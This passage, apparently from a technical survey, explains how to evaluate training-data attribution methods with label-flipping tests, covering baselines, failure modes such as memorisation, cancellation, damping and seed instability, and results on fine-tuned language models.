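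BoostIn and LeafInfSP had the best average ranks, slightly ahead of plain training loss, but all three found similar numbers of wrong labels. These results come from the 13 smaller datasets because some of the slower methods could not handle the rest, though the trends were much the same across all 22. An average rank can exaggerate a small advantage, since a method gets the better rank on every dataset even if it finds only one more wrong label than its rival on each.

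Two features of the set-up affect how much the comparison shows. The influence methods had extra information because they measured influence on validation examples with unchanged labels, while the loss baseline used only the corrupted training data. The 40% flip rate also limited how far apart the methods could be. Random inspection finds a wrong label 40% of the time, so even a perfect ranking can find only 2.5 times as many.

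Leave-one-out retraining did poorly throughout the study, although researchers often treat it as the gold standard for attribution. Brophy and colleagues found that removing one example can change the structure of the trees, which adds noise to the measured effects. Because of this noise, exact retraining was worse at identifying wrong labels than an approximation that takes less compute.

George and colleagues also compared influence-style scores with simpler ones on 19 text and tabular datasets. They tested TracIn, self-influence and a representer-based score alongside loss, AUM and several other detectors, using linear and boosted-tree models. Some label errors were random, and others came from imperfect automatic labeling rules. To compare the detectors, they corrected the 10% of labels that each one rated most likely to be wrong, retrained the model, and measured the test loss.

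No detector was clearly best. AGRA was the most consistent, but the detectors' results overlapped considerably. AGRA compares the gradient of each example with the average gradient of a batch of other examples and flags those that point in a different direction. This is close to an attribution score, because it is a normalised gradient dot product with other training data. Performance on random errors showed no clear correlation with performance on rule-based errors, so a baseline that is easy to beat on uniform flips may be hard to beat on realistic ones.

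### Scores from untrained networks

An untrained network can also serve as a control, because its parameters are random and no training example has affected them. If attribution scores from this network still identify flipped labels, some of the method's success on a trained network may not depend on what that network learned.

*Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* tested scores computed from randomly initialised models with the influence function, TracIn, TRAK and representer points. The models were logistic regression and a three-layer network on MNIST, and the image network ResNet-9 on the cat and dog images in CIFAR-10. The tests used 1,000 examples with 10% of the labels flipped.

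The first three methods had AUC-ROCs above 0.5, while representer points were close to chance. TRAK did best, and its results improved as it averaged over more random networks. The paper shows the AUC-ROCs as bars without listing their values, so the effect size is hard to judge. With 100 flipped and 900 clean examples, the AUC-ROC of a method with no information has a standard error of about 0.03, so a single AUC-ROC needs to be above roughly 0.56 to be distinguishable from chance.

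The researchers suggest that gradients in an untrained network already point towards a lower loss. This is possible because the gradient depends on the recorded label from the start, through the residual p − y, where p is again the vector of predicted probabilities. An untrained network with ten classes gives each class a probability of roughly 0.1, so the label term for two examples, (p − y)·(p′ − y′), is about 0.9 if their recorded labels match and about −0.1 if they differ.

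Similar images tend to have similar features even in a random network, so their gradients align when their labels agree and point slightly away from each other when their labels differ. Comparing one example's gradient with those of other examples is therefore a kind of nearest-neighbour label check that requires no training.

Self-influence compares an example with itself, so the label term is 0.9 whichever label the example has. TRAK's score can still depend on the labels of other examples, because it contains the term φᵀ(ΦᵀΦ)⁻¹φ, where φ is the example's projected gradient and the rows of Φ are the projected gradients of all the training examples. If 100 cat images have identical features, unrelated to those of any other class, and 91 are labelled "cat" while the other nine each have a different wrong label, this term is 0.011 for a correctly labelled cat and 0.89 for a mislabelled one,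 even though the network has learned nothing.

This could explain TRAK's result on MNIST, but not on cats and dogs. With two equally likely classes, flipping a label only reverses the sign of the gradient, and this term ignores the sign.

It doesn't explain TracIn's result either, because TracIn's self-influence is a squared gradient length. If the random initialisation treats all classes alike, the classes are equally common and the flips are uniform, then TracIn's AUC-ROC must average 0.5 over many initialisations. A single random network can still score higher or lower, because it gives similar outputs for images of the same class and may by luck favour the correct class for many of them. The same reasoning applies to the influence function in logistic regression, where the Hessian doesn't depend on the labels. Results above 0.5 for these two methods are convincing only if they hold over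 many initialisations.

One baseline is the same attribution score computed from several untrained copies of the model, with the same corruption mask. If the trained model has an AUC-ROC of 0.90 and the untrained copies average 0.75, then 0.25 of the trained model's 0.40 gain over chance was available without training. For a fine-tuned model, the baseline uses the pretrained model before fine-tuning.

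Untrained scores are a problem for other tests as well as label flipping. In the same paper, TRAK scores from GPT-2, an early language model, had an LDS of 0.182 before fine-tuning on a collection of Wikipedia articles and 0.161 afterwards. Gradients from before training can therefore help predict the effects of training, and the researchers present this as a way to save computation. But such scores can't describe what a particular trained model learned, because they are the same whatever happens during training.

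### What influence can add to loss

Influence functions can beat loss, as Koh and Liang's spam experiment showed. They also account for leverage, which loss ignores, and with a trusted set they can find repeated errors that the model has learned well. An attribution score can also show which predictions a wrong label affects, whereas loss gives only one number per training example.

If BoostIn and training loss find flipped labels equally well, someone who only wants to clean a dataset has a reason to use the loss. For someone who wants to trace predictions to training data, the tie means the test gives little evidence that BoostIn does more than measure how badly the model fits each label.

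### A minimum set and how to tune it

A reasonable minimum set of baselines is random order, final training loss, the margin of average probabilities, gradient norm, and the attribution method's own scores from untrained models. The gradient norm should cover the same layers as the attribution method. Nearest-neighbour disagreement is worth adding when good features are available, especially if the attribution method compares training examples with a trusted set. Out-of-sample confidence is useful when the network has learned most of the wrong labels. It takes little extra compute with TRAK if each of TRAK's models trains on a random half of the data, because each example is then left out of training for about half of the models.

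Every baseline should have access to the same stages of training as the attribution method, because the stage can affect the results. Jung, Song and colleagues (2024), in *A Simple Remedy for Dataset Bias via Self-Influence*, used self-influence to look for correctly labelled examples that contradict a misleading pattern in the data, such as a seabird photographed away from the sea. With fully trained networks, precision was mostly below 25%. It improved with a network trained for only five epochs, using a loss function that emphasises easy examples. Since both the training time and the loss function changed, a fair comparison with a loss baseline would compute each example's loss from that same early network.

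Tuning only some of the methods can also distort the results. On CIFAR-10 labels combined from three annotators, Pickler and colleagues tested CTRL, a detector that groups examples by how their loss changes during training. CTRL missed 44.5% of the errors with default settings, and 26.2% when the researchers chose its settings using known errors in 1% of the training data. The same tuning hardly changed the results for the margin of average probabilities, which missed 23.3% of the errors before tuning and 22.9% after. With both methods untuned, CTRL trailed by 21.2 percentage points, and tuning CTRL alone would have cut that gap to 2.9.

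Each method should therefore get a similar number of trial settings, chosen on a separate corrupted dataset. Accuracy on noisy validation labels can help choose how to train the model, but it's a poor guide to how many suspicious examples to remove. When George and colleagues used noisy validation data to choose this number, the result was usually zero.

If the attribution method uses a trusted set, the baselines should have access to it too. The tester can add the trusted examples to the training data of the model used to compute the loss, or compare each training example with its nearest trusted neighbours. Otherwise, the attribution method may beat them only because it had access to additional correct labels.

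## Known failures and how to recognise them

An AUC-ROC near 0.5 may have a cause other than a poor attribution method. Every example may have the same score, or the network may have fitted the flipped labels so closely that the gradients for those examples are almost zero. A high AUC-ROC can also be misleading, for instance when unusual but correctly labelled examples fill the top of the ranking. A quick check can detect most of these problems, often without the corruption mask.

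### Scores that cannot vary

Grad-Cos is the cosine of the angle between two gradients, or Grad-Dot divided by the lengths of both. For self-influence the two gradients are the same vector g, so

Grad-Cos(z, z) = g·g / (‖g‖ ‖g‖) = 1

If a method gives every example the same self-influence score, its AUC-ROC is 0.5 however good the method is, because ties count as half. Deng and colleagues point this out in their benchmark, where Grad-Cos was at chance on flipped labels. Its LDS there was better than chance for both logistic regression and neural networks, so Grad-Cos scores do contain information about influence, though none of it is in the self-influence scores.

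In practice the AUC-ROC may not be exactly 0.5. Rounding can turn some of the cosines into 0.9999999 and others into 1.0000001, and the AUC-ROC then depends on the rounding errors. If the software adds a small constant ε to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero, the score becomes ‖g‖²/(‖g‖² + ε), which rises with the gradient norm. If ε is large enough to change the computed scores, the tester is unknowingly ranking examples by gradient norm, and may get a good AUC-ROC for that reason alone.

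The cosine between an example and itself is always 1, so it can't be used to rank examples by self-influence. Printing the smallest score, the largest score and the number of distinct values reveals the problem. Using a trusted set as the target fixes it, because the cosine between two different examples can vary. Any other score that divides by the self-influence of both examples in this way has the same problem.

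### Networks that have memorised the flips

A network memorises a flipped label when it fits that label individually, even though similar examples contradict it. The example's gradient then shrinks along with its loss. With two classes, ‖p − y‖² equals 2(1 − q)², where q is the predicted probability of the recorded label. This is 0.0002 for a memorised flip with q = 0.99 and 0.02 for a clean example with q = 0.90. If their feature vectors have the same length, the clean example's squared gradient norm is 100 times larger, so ranking by gradient norm places it above the flip.

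Ko, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis*, trained ResNet-18 for 100 epochs on 2,000 CIFAR-10 images, after assigning random classes to 20% of them. With influence functions, a reviewer would have to check 75% of the images to find about 80% of the errors, whichever end of the ranking they started from, while checking 75% in random order would find 75% of the errors. Ko and colleagues explain that self-influence measures the size of the gradient, which can be smaller for a mislabelled image than for a clean one. The scores probably held little information about which labels were wrong, because if the ranking had only been reversed, starting from the other end would have worked.

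Ko and colleagues' own method takes a few gradient steps that raise the loss on the target examples, here the training set itself, and ranks the training examples by how much their loss changes. A memorised flip has a tiny gradient at first, but its loss can rise quickly once the parameters move, because few similar examples support its label. They report finding over 80% of the errors by checking the first 300 images. Checking 300 images can reveal at most 75% of 400 errors, so either the figure is approximate or some of the randomly assigned labels matched the originals, which would leave about 360 errors.

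Earlier checkpoints help because networks usually fit the clean majority first. *MisDetect* (Deng, Chai and colleagues, 2024), which presents a system for finding wrong labels, explains this using the average gradient of a training batch. A training step reduces an example's loss most when the example's gradient points in the same direction as the average. Clean examples outnumber mislabelled ones and their gradients point in similar directions, so they largely determine the average, and their loss falls faster.

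The next table shows 2(1 − p)² for the two examples above at three checkpoints during training. If step sizes and feature lengths are equal, this value is each checkpoint's contribution to TracIn.

| Checkpoint | Flipped: p | Flipped: contribution | Clean: p | Clean: contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.50 | 0.5000 | 0.50 | 0.5000 |
| After two epochs | 0.10 | 1.6200 | 0.80 | 0.0800 |
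| End of training | 0.99 | 0.0002 | 0.90 | 0.0200 |
| Sum | | 2.1202 | | 0.6000 |

TracIn's sum over checkpoints ranks the flipped example first, but only because of the middle checkpoint. A checkpoint from before training doesn't separate the flipped example from the other one, and a checkpoint from the end ranks the other one higher. TracIn weights each checkpoint by its step size, so if training starts with a very low learning rate, the most useful checkpoint may get little weight.

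*MisDetect* determines when to stop relying on the loss without using information about which labels are wrong. It divides each example's loss by the total loss to get a share qᵢ, then computes the entropy of these shares, −Σ qᵢ log qᵢ. Entropy is high when the loss is spread evenly over the examples and low when a few examples account for most of it.

Suppose two of ten examples have flipped labels. Before training, all ten have the same loss, and the entropy of their normalised losses is 2.30. Once the clean examples have a loss of 0.1 and the flipped ones a loss of 4, the entropy drops to 1.12. When the network has memorised the flipped labels, and the losses are 0.05 for clean examples and 0.1 for flipped ones, the entropy is back up to 2.25. *MisDetect* stops its early-loss stage after the entropy has risen for three epochs in a row. On 15 datasets, the full system's F1 was on average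 14% higher than that of Cleanlab, a tool based on confident learning. The system also includes an influence check and a separate classifier, so this result doesn't show how much the early loss contributed.

The typical symptom of memorisation is an AUC-ROC that is high at early checkpoints and falls as training accuracy approaches 100%. The tester can include early checkpoints in the score, choosing them by a rule such as the entropy minimum rather than by their AUC-ROC. Reporting the final-model result is also useful, since many users will only have the final model.

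### Rare and ambiguous clean examples

Correctly labelled examples that are rare or hard to read can have self-influence as high as that of flipped ones. Among the MNIST digits that Zhu and Cangelosi found at the top of their ranking, two labelled 3 look more like malformed 8s, two labelled 7 could be 4s or 9s, and one labelled 2 is barely legible. Their count of 16 out of 20 combines wrong and ambiguous labels, so the share of actual errors may be much lower. A label-flipping test would count all these digits as clean unless the tester happened to flip their labels.

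A small group of unusual clean examples ranked above the flipped ones hardly affects the AUC-ROC. Suppose a dataset has 500 flipped and 4,500 clean examples, and a method ranks 100 unusual clean examples first, then all the flipped ones, then the remaining clean ones. The AUC-ROC is still 0.98, but average precision is only about 0.64, and a reviewer who checks the top 100 examples finds no flipped labels.

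*Make Every Example Count* (Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova, 2023) reports a similar pattern with the language model LongT5 on Natural Questions, a set of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The researchers shuffled the answers of 10% of the examples so that each one changed. With scores from the last layers, the top 20% of the ranking contained only 29% of the changed answers, but the top 30% contained 94%. About 15% of the examples in the top fifth therefore had changed answers, compared with 65% of those in the next tenth. The AUC-ROC must lie between 0.74 and 0.86, which does not show how few changed answers were at the top.

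Bejan and colleagues suggest that other outliers, already in the dataset and more harmful to the model, ranked highest. Experts had checked 205 of the original examples, and none of those with a wrong label ranked in the top 20%. The sample is small, but it suggests that high self-influence in this dataset mostly reflected something other than wrong labels.

Self-influence can mistake rare but correctly labelled examples for mislabelled ones, and using early checkpoints can make this worse. Myrtakis, Tsamardinos and Christophides (2024), in *A Comparative Analysis of Influence Signals for Data Debugging*, made one class rare in each of three tabular datasets and checked whether self-influence picked out its examples. On the two datasets with more than two classes, scores summed over all epochs almost never did. Scores from the first epoch alone found all the rare examples in one dataset and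 gave an F1 of about 0.6 in the other. This is useful for finding rare examples, but in a label-flipping test they would all be false positives.

*MisDetect* also tends to flag clean examples with irregular features or few similar neighbours. To filter them out, it trains a model on the examples with the lowest loss, estimates how far adding each suspect would move the parameters, and leaves flagged only those that would move them furthest. The most unusual clean examples may still be flagged, because the estimate uses the inverse Hessian, which gives extra weight to directions that few of the low-loss examples share.

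To check for this failure, the tester can train the same network on the original labels and note which examples already have high self-influence. If the same examples fill the top of the ranking after the flips, they are naturally difficult and worth inspecting by hand, in case some of the original labels are wrong. Reporting precision at the top of the ranking alongside the AUC-ROC lets readers see the problem.

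### Influence that cancels out

A flipped example's negative scores can cancel against its positive ones when the tester adds up its scores over a trusted set. The table below shows three ways of combining scores on four trusted examples. A positive score means the training example helps.

| Training example | Scores on four trusted examples | Sum | Sum of absolute values | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
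| Flipped | −0.6, −0.5, +0.6, +0.5 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| Clean, little effect | −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Clean, helpful | +0.6, +0.5, +0.6, +0.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0.0 |

Summing the scores doesn't distinguish the flipped example from one with little effect, and summing their absolute values doesn't distinguish it from a helpful one. Summing the absolute values of only the negative scores gives the flipped example the highest total.

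Myrtakis and colleagues compared four ways of turning TracIn scores into one number per training example: self-influence, the plain sum over validation examples, the average absolute value, and a class-based score that takes the lowest total for any class. They used three image datasets and three tabular ones, corrupted 10% of the training data, and repeated each experiment with five seeds. Self-influence was the best at finding uniform flips and the plain sum was the worst, which they attribute to positive and negative influence cancelling out. They recommend summing the two separately.

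A sign error could also explain the poor result of the plain sum. The paper defines positive influence as helpful, yet it describes ranking every score from highest to lowest. If the code did the same, the plain sum would rank the most harmful examples last. Reversing the ranking would distinguish a sign error from cancellation, because it would correct only the sign error.

In the same study, the F1 of self-influence was lower at lower flip rates and substantially lower when only one class contained errors. Part of the drop at low flip rates comes from how F1 was calculated. The researchers flagged as many examples as there were errors, so a random ranking would have an F1 of 0.01 at a 1% flip rate and 0.30 at a 30% rate.

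To look for cancellation without the mask, the tester can divide the absolute value of each example's summed scores by the sum of the scores' absolute values. This ratio is 0 for the flipped example in the table and 1 for the helpful one. If many examples have large individual scores but a ratio close to 0, the plain sum discards most of the information.

### Scores that change from run to run

K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested how much attribution scores depend on the randomness of training. They trained small convolutional networks on 1,000 MNIST images to tell zeros from ones. For each of 200 test images, they ranked the training images by score in two networks that differed only in random initialisation and data order, and measured the share of the top 10% that the two rankings had in common. This overlap would be about 10% for unrelated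 rankings. They repeated the comparison with scores averaged over 20 networks on each side.

| Method | Single networks: Spearman | Single networks: overlap | Averages of 20: Spearman | Averages of 20: overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | 0.050 | 17.5% | 0.130 | 25.8% |
| Influence function | 0.035 | 28.9% | −0.004 | 28.9% |
| TracIn | 0.746 | 62.4% | 0.936 | 81.7% |
| Representer points | 0.935 | 67.5% | 0.995 | 93.5% |
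| Grad-Dot | 0.604 | 57.8% | 0.749 | 87.3% |
| Grad-Cos | 0.896 | 62.2% | 0.991 | 89.4% |

K and Søgaard call all five attribution methods unstable, but the influence function was far less stable than the others, and averaging didn't help it. Initialisation affected TracIn more than data order did. The overlap was 55.8% when only the initialisation changed and 78.6% when only the data order changed.

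A method can produce stable scores and still perform poorly. Representer points were the most stable method on MNIST, but on a similar dataset of handwritten letters they failed to pick out training images that had been poisoned with a trigger pattern and a changed label. TracIn found these images.

Most label-flipping tests use self-influence, which seems to be more stable than the influence on test images that K and Søgaard measured. Bejan and colleagues trained pairs of models that differed in random seed, data order and batch size, then compared the top 10% of their self-influence rankings. With influence functions on the last layers, the overlap was 87.7% for LongT5 on Natural Questions and 51.0% for a translation model. With TracIn, it was 87.0% and 64.8%.

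Bejan and colleagues think the overlap was lower for the translation model because its dataset of sentence pairs from the web is very noisy. Another possible reason is that they fine-tuned LongT5 but trained the translation model from scratch, so the two LongT5 models started from much more similar parameters. They also approximated the inverse Hessian, whereas K and Søgaard computed it exactly, so self-influence may not explain the whole difference between the two studies.

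Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, studied how randomness in training affects a label-flipping test. They changed 10% of the labels in small subsets of MNIST and CIFAR-10 to the highest-scoring wrong class and took 50 samples of the trained network. In their main experiments, these were the last five checkpoints from each of ten runs. The fraction of wrong labels found varied widely between samples, so a test using only one could have given a good or a poor result.

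The small datasets account for some of this spread. The MNIST subset had 150 images and therefore 15 wrong labels, so finding one more of them changes the result by almost seven percentage points. The paper shows the spread only in a plot, so it is hard to say how much would remain with thousands of flipped labels.

Nguyen, Seo and Oh also tested whether the effect of each training image on each test image was distinguishable from noise. For leave-one-out retraining on the MNIST subset, the average p-value was 0.331 when the initialisation varied and 0.025 when only the composition of the training batches varied. Fixing the initialisation can therefore make an attribution method look more reliable than it would be for someone who trains a new model. With a fine-tuned vision transformer, the average p-value was 0.786 even though only the batches varied.

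In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on part of MNIST twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of the digit 1. One of these images had a high influence score when the network saw it first and a much lower score when the network saw it second. Influence functions, TracIn and TRAK all gave inconsistent scores when the data order changed.

The usual remedy is to average over runs, but Panda and colleagues point out that an average can hide important differences. Removing one example might raise accuracy by 0.1 percentage points in every run, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten. The average gain is the same, but someone who retrains once will probably notice only the first. Their method instead uses a single training run and measures how easily one can tell from the gradients whether a batch contained the example.

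Runs with nearly the same AUC-ROC can still rank examples differently. Suppose two runs each place 346 of 500 flipped labels in their top 500. If the two sets of flips are unrelated, they have only about 239 in common. Anyone who wants to act on individual scores should therefore check how much the top examples overlap between runs, as well as how much the AUC-ROC varies. A tester who averages an attribution method's scores over several models should average the baselines' scores over the same number of models.

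### Damping, iterations and layers

An influence function can also give different results for the same trained model, depending on its settings. The most important one is often damping, the stabilising constant λ that practical versions add to the Hessian. For a simplified example, take a logistic regression model in which every input has length 1. One memorised flip with p = 0.99 is the only example in its direction, and 100 clean examples with p = 0.90 share another direction at right angles to it. Each example adds p(1 − p) to the curvature in its direction, so the totals are 0.0099 for the flip and 9 for the clean examples. Writing δ for λ multiplied by the number of training examples, the self-influence scores are

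flipped: (1 − 0.99)² / (0.0099 + δ)

clean: (1 − 0.90)² / (9 + δ)

| δ | Flipped example | Each clean example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0101 | 0.0011 |
| 0.01 | 0.0050 | 0.0011 |
| 1 | 0.0001 | 0.0010 |

With little damping, the inverse Hessian compensates for the flipped example's tiny gradient, because no other example supports its label. With more damping, this correction disappears and the clean examples rank higher. In a training set of 1,000 examples, the last two rows correspond to a λ of 0.00001 and 0.001, either of which might look harmless. With very strong damping, the influence function ranks examples by gradient norm alone.

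Too little damping causes a different problem in neural networks, where the Hessian can have negative eigenvalues. If an eigenvalue is −0.0010, adding a λ of 0.0011 before inverting gives 10,000, while adding 0.0009 gives −10,000. This may be why K and Søgaard, who computed the inverse Hessian exactly, saw large changes in the scores after small changes in damping. Zhu and Cangelosi describe one solution, which is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative eigenvalues.

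Iterative methods such as LiSSA also need a suitable step size α. Each LiSSA iteration multiplies the remaining error along an eigenvector by 1 − α(h + λ), where h is the eigenvalue. If α(h + λ) is 2.01, the factor is −1.01, and more iterations make the result worse. The error grows about 2.7-fold over 100 iterations and about 21,000-fold over 1,000.

Ko and colleagues found that influence functions can fail when run for too many iterations. They used them to find exact copies of test images in the CIFAR-10 training data. The copy ranked first in 30% of cases with 100 iterations, in 45% with 1,000 and in none with 10,000. They suggest that errors accumulated because large networks rarely meet the condition for convergence.

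The choice of layers also affects the results. When Bejan and colleagues shuffled answers, the top 30% of the ranking contained 94% of the changed answers with the last layers but only 84% with the first. The next table shows the overlap between two LongT5 models in the top 10% of their self-influence rankings on the original data.

| Difference between the two models | First layers | Last layers |
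|---|---|---|
| Seed, data order and batch size | 77.8% | 87.7% |
| Size (220 or 770 million parameters) | 68.1% | 42.0% |
| Type of attention mechanism | 61.2% | 41.9% |

The last layers gave more stable rankings when the architecture stayed the same, and the first layers did when it changed. A tester who computes scores on a small model to save compute and then applies them to a larger one may therefore do better with the first layers, or with all layers, which gave an overlap of 67.9% between the two sizes.

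The tester can check the settings without the mask by computing the scores again with ten times the damping and with twice as many iterations, then comparing the rankings. If the rankings differ a lot, the AUC-ROC describes only one setting of the method, and the report should give results for several.

### From symptom to likely cause

| Symptom | Likely cause to check |
|---|---|
| AUC-ROC at or very near 0.5, with almost identical scores | Normalisation that makes self-influence constant |
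| AUC-ROC falls during training as accuracy on the flipped labels rises | Memorised flips |
| AUC-ROC well below 0.5 | A sign error, or memorised flips |
| High AUC-ROC, but few flips at the very top | Rare or ambiguous clean examples, or errors in the original labels |
| Sums near zero, although individual scores are large | Cancellation across targets |
| Different results or top examples with each seed | Training randomness, or too few flips |
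| Negative self-influence on the loss | A sign error, or too little damping |
| Scores that keep growing with more iterations | An iterative solver that does not converge |
| Influence function ranks examples almost exactly as gradient norm does | Too much damping |

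## The test on fine-tuned language models

A language model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Developers pretrain it on a very large collection of text, then fine-tune it on a smaller dataset for a specific purpose. If that purpose is classification, such as judging whether a film review is positive, every example has a label that the tester can flip as before. Examples used to fine-tune a model to write answers have no label to flip, so the tester has to define what a wrong answer is, and the mistake may be a single token in a long and otherwise correct response.

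The other difficulty is the size of each example's gradient, which has one entry for every parameter in use. Many tests therefore use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the pretrained weights and adds the product of two small trainable matrices, A and B, to some of the weight matrices. For a 1,024 × 1,024 weight matrix, A and B have 4,096 entries in total at rank 2, compared with about a million in the full matrix.

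### Flipping labels in GLUE

The usual set-up for classification comes from *DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023). The paper fine-tunes the language model RoBERTa with LoRA on partly mislabelled training data from two-class tasks in GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding datasets. Each training example's score is its average influence on the validation loss.

Kwon and colleagues also proposed a faster approximation of the influence function. Let gᵢ be the loss gradient of training example i in one layer and λ the damping. They replace the Hessian with the average of gᵢgᵢᵀ, then swap the order of averaging and inverting:

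((1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹ ≈ (1/n) Σ (gᵢgᵢᵀ + λI)⁻¹

Each inverse on the right has a simple formula, so the whole expression becomes (I − M)/λ, where

M = (1/n) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ / (λ + ‖gᵢ‖²)

Without M, this would be Grad-Dot multiplied by a constant. The eigenvalues of M always add up to less than 1, so DataInf can shrink at most one direction by more than half, while the exact inverse can shrink many. This difference matters more in a layer with many parameters. Kwon and colleagues' bound on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters, so they recommend DataInf particularly for LoRA.

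In *Toward Efficient Influence Function*, Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri (2025) used the same set-up to compare ways of compressing gradients. They flipped 20% of the training labels, fine-tuned RoBERTa with LoRA at ranks 2 and 8, and averaged the AUC-ROC over five runs. Their method, Dropout, keeps 16 randomly chosen entries of the gradient. Two other methods reduce the gradient to 16 numbers, one by random projection and the other by principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the gradients vary most.

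The first number in each cell is for rank 2 and the second for rank 8. The task in MRPC and QQP is to decide whether two texts mean the same thing, in QNLI whether a sentence answers a question, and in SST-2 whether a film review is positive.

| Method | MRPC | QNLI | QQP | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiSSA, 10 iterations | 0.665 / 0.617 | 0.498 / 0.500 | 0.578 / 0.609 | 0.509 / 0.478 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.687 / 0.691 | 0.639 / 0.697 | 0.666 / 0.627 | 0.814 / 0.610 |
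| DataInf | 0.789 / 0.794 | 0.753 / 0.793 | 0.723 / 0.785 | 0.934 / 0.821 |
| Random projection | 0.823 / 0.844 | 0.786 / 0.833 | 0.793 / 0.821 | 0.933 / 0.828 |
| PCA | 0.833 / 0.850 | 0.792 / 0.841 | 0.803 / 0.832 | 0.932 / 0.827 |
| Dropout | 0.825 / 0.842 | 0.791 / 0.836 | 0.791 / 0.825 | 0.935 / 0.838 |
| Uncompressed influence function | 0.832 / – | 0.794 / – | 0.807 / – | 0.802 / – |

The three compression methods matched or beat DataInf everywhere, and Grad-Dot was clearly worse in most cases. LiSSA was at chance on QNLI and SST-2. The compression methods never differed by more than 0.012, too little to rank them. On SST-2, their averages fell from about 0.93 at rank 2 to a lower level at rank 8, where their standard deviations were about 0.2. A single failed run may explain the drop, since four runs at 0.93 and one at 0.43 would produce that spread.

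On SST-2, the uncompressed influence function was worse at detecting flipped labels than several approximations of it. Zhang and Mohammadi Amiri suggest that the full gradients contain redundant information that interferes with detection. They did not include a ranking by training loss, so we can't tell whether any of these methods improves on that much simpler score.

### Which layers find the flipped labels

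Even with LoRA, the tester has to choose which layers to score. In 2022, Yeh, Taly and colleagues recommended the first layer, the word embeddings, because of what they called the cancellation effect. If training examples push a weight in opposite directions, the weight hardly moves, yet their large gradients still enter the influence scores. The researchers argued that scores are less informative for layers with more cancellation, and that the embeddings have the least cancellation.

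Vitel and Chhabra (2025), in *First is Not Really Better Than Last*, tested this advice on eight GLUE datasets and four models: RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B. They used up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20% of the labels, and fine-tuned for ten epochs. They took the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss and scored the examples separately using the embeddings, each of four equal groups of attention layers, and the classification head (the final layer, which outputs the class scores). They then removed the 30% of examples scored as most harmful, fine-tuned again, and measured test accuracy. They repeated everything with ten seeds.

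The embeddings did have the least cancellation, but a layer's cancellation correlated only weakly with the accuracy after filtering (between −0.4 and 0.3). The best layers depended on the model. With averaged scores, the best results came from the last quarter of the attention layers in RoBERTa and from the first half in the three other models. The classification head did poorly. On Mistral, the best layers led to accuracies 10–15% higher than the worst. Within the attention layers, the B matrices that LoRA adds to the value projections (which determine what information one token passes to another) found the most flipped labels.

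How the scores were combined mattered as much as the choice of layer. Vitel and Chhabra compared averaging with two alternatives, Rank and Vote. Rank adds up each training example's rank across layers and validation examples. In Vote, for each layer and validation example, the most harmful training example gets k votes, the next gets k − 1, and so on down to zero.

Suppose a flipped example has scores of −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 and +0.9 on four validation examples, where negative means harmful. One clean example scores 0.05 on all four, and another scores 0.10. The averages are 0.075, 0.05 and 0.10, so the first clean example ranks as the most harmful by average. With k = 2, the flipped example gets 6 votes and the clean ones get 5 and 1, because the large positive score loses the flipped example votes on only one validation example.

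Vote improved Grad-Dot and DataInf on Mistral, and it moved Grad-Dot on Mistral's classification head from 12th place to a tie for first. Averaging had apparently hidden useful information in the head. But Vote made the cosine method worse on Mistral, and some of the smaller models' results on the CoLA and QQP datasets fell. Unlike averaging, Rank and Vote ignore validation examples that the model misclassifies. Some of the gain may come from leaving out these examples, whose large loss gradients can dominate an average.

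### Does finding flips predict better accuracy?

Retraining after every choice of layer and method takes a lot of compute, so Vitel and Chhabra looked for a measure that predicts the resulting accuracy with less. Their noise detection rate (NDR) is the share of all flipped labels found in the 30% of examples they would remove, which is one point on the inspection curve. Their AUC is the area under the whole curve. They would remove 1,350 of the 4,500 examples, but only 900 have flipped labels, so even with a perfect ranking they would remove 450 clean ones.

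The table gives the Spearman correlation of each measure with test accuracy after filtering and retraining, as a range over five influence methods.

| Aggregation | Measure | RoBERTa-Large | Llama-3.2 1B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | NDR | 0.4–0.7 | 0.5–0.6 | 0.4–0.6 |
| Average | AUC | 0.3–0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3–0.5 |
| Rank | NDR | 0.5–0.7 | 0.1–0.6 | 0.2–0.6 |
| Rank | AUC | 0.5–0.7 | 0.0–0.6 | 0.1–0.7 |
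| Vote | NDR | 0.7–0.8 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–0.9 |
| Vote | AUC | 0.6–0.8 | 0.2–0.6 | 0.4–0.8 |

With ordinary averaging, finding more flipped labels is only a moderately good sign that filtering will help. NDR predicts accuracy slightly better than AUC there, probably because it describes exactly the set of examples that Vitel and Chhabra removed. The correlations of 0.8 and above appear only with Vote, and never for Llama. Accuracy also depends on which clean examples the filter discards. On CoLA, some filters that left flipped labels in the data gave RoBERTa higher accuracy than the ideal filter did.

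On Llama, none of the methods with averaged scores beat removing 30% of the examples at random, even when they removed a large share of the flipped labels. Vitel and Chhabra then used only the value-projection B matrices in layers 8 and 9, where the NDR was highest. Cosine scores combined with Vote now beat random removal (p < 0.01), but DataInf with Vote did not (p = 0.47). Choosing layers by NDR requires the corruption mask, so a user without the mask could not expect a result this good.

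### Corrupting free-text answers

When the model writes its answers, the tester can replace a correct response with a wrong one. Bejan and colleagues shuffled whole answers between questions, which makes the entire response wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues instead corrupted either the final answer or the reasoning, and checked separately whether attribution could find each kind of error.

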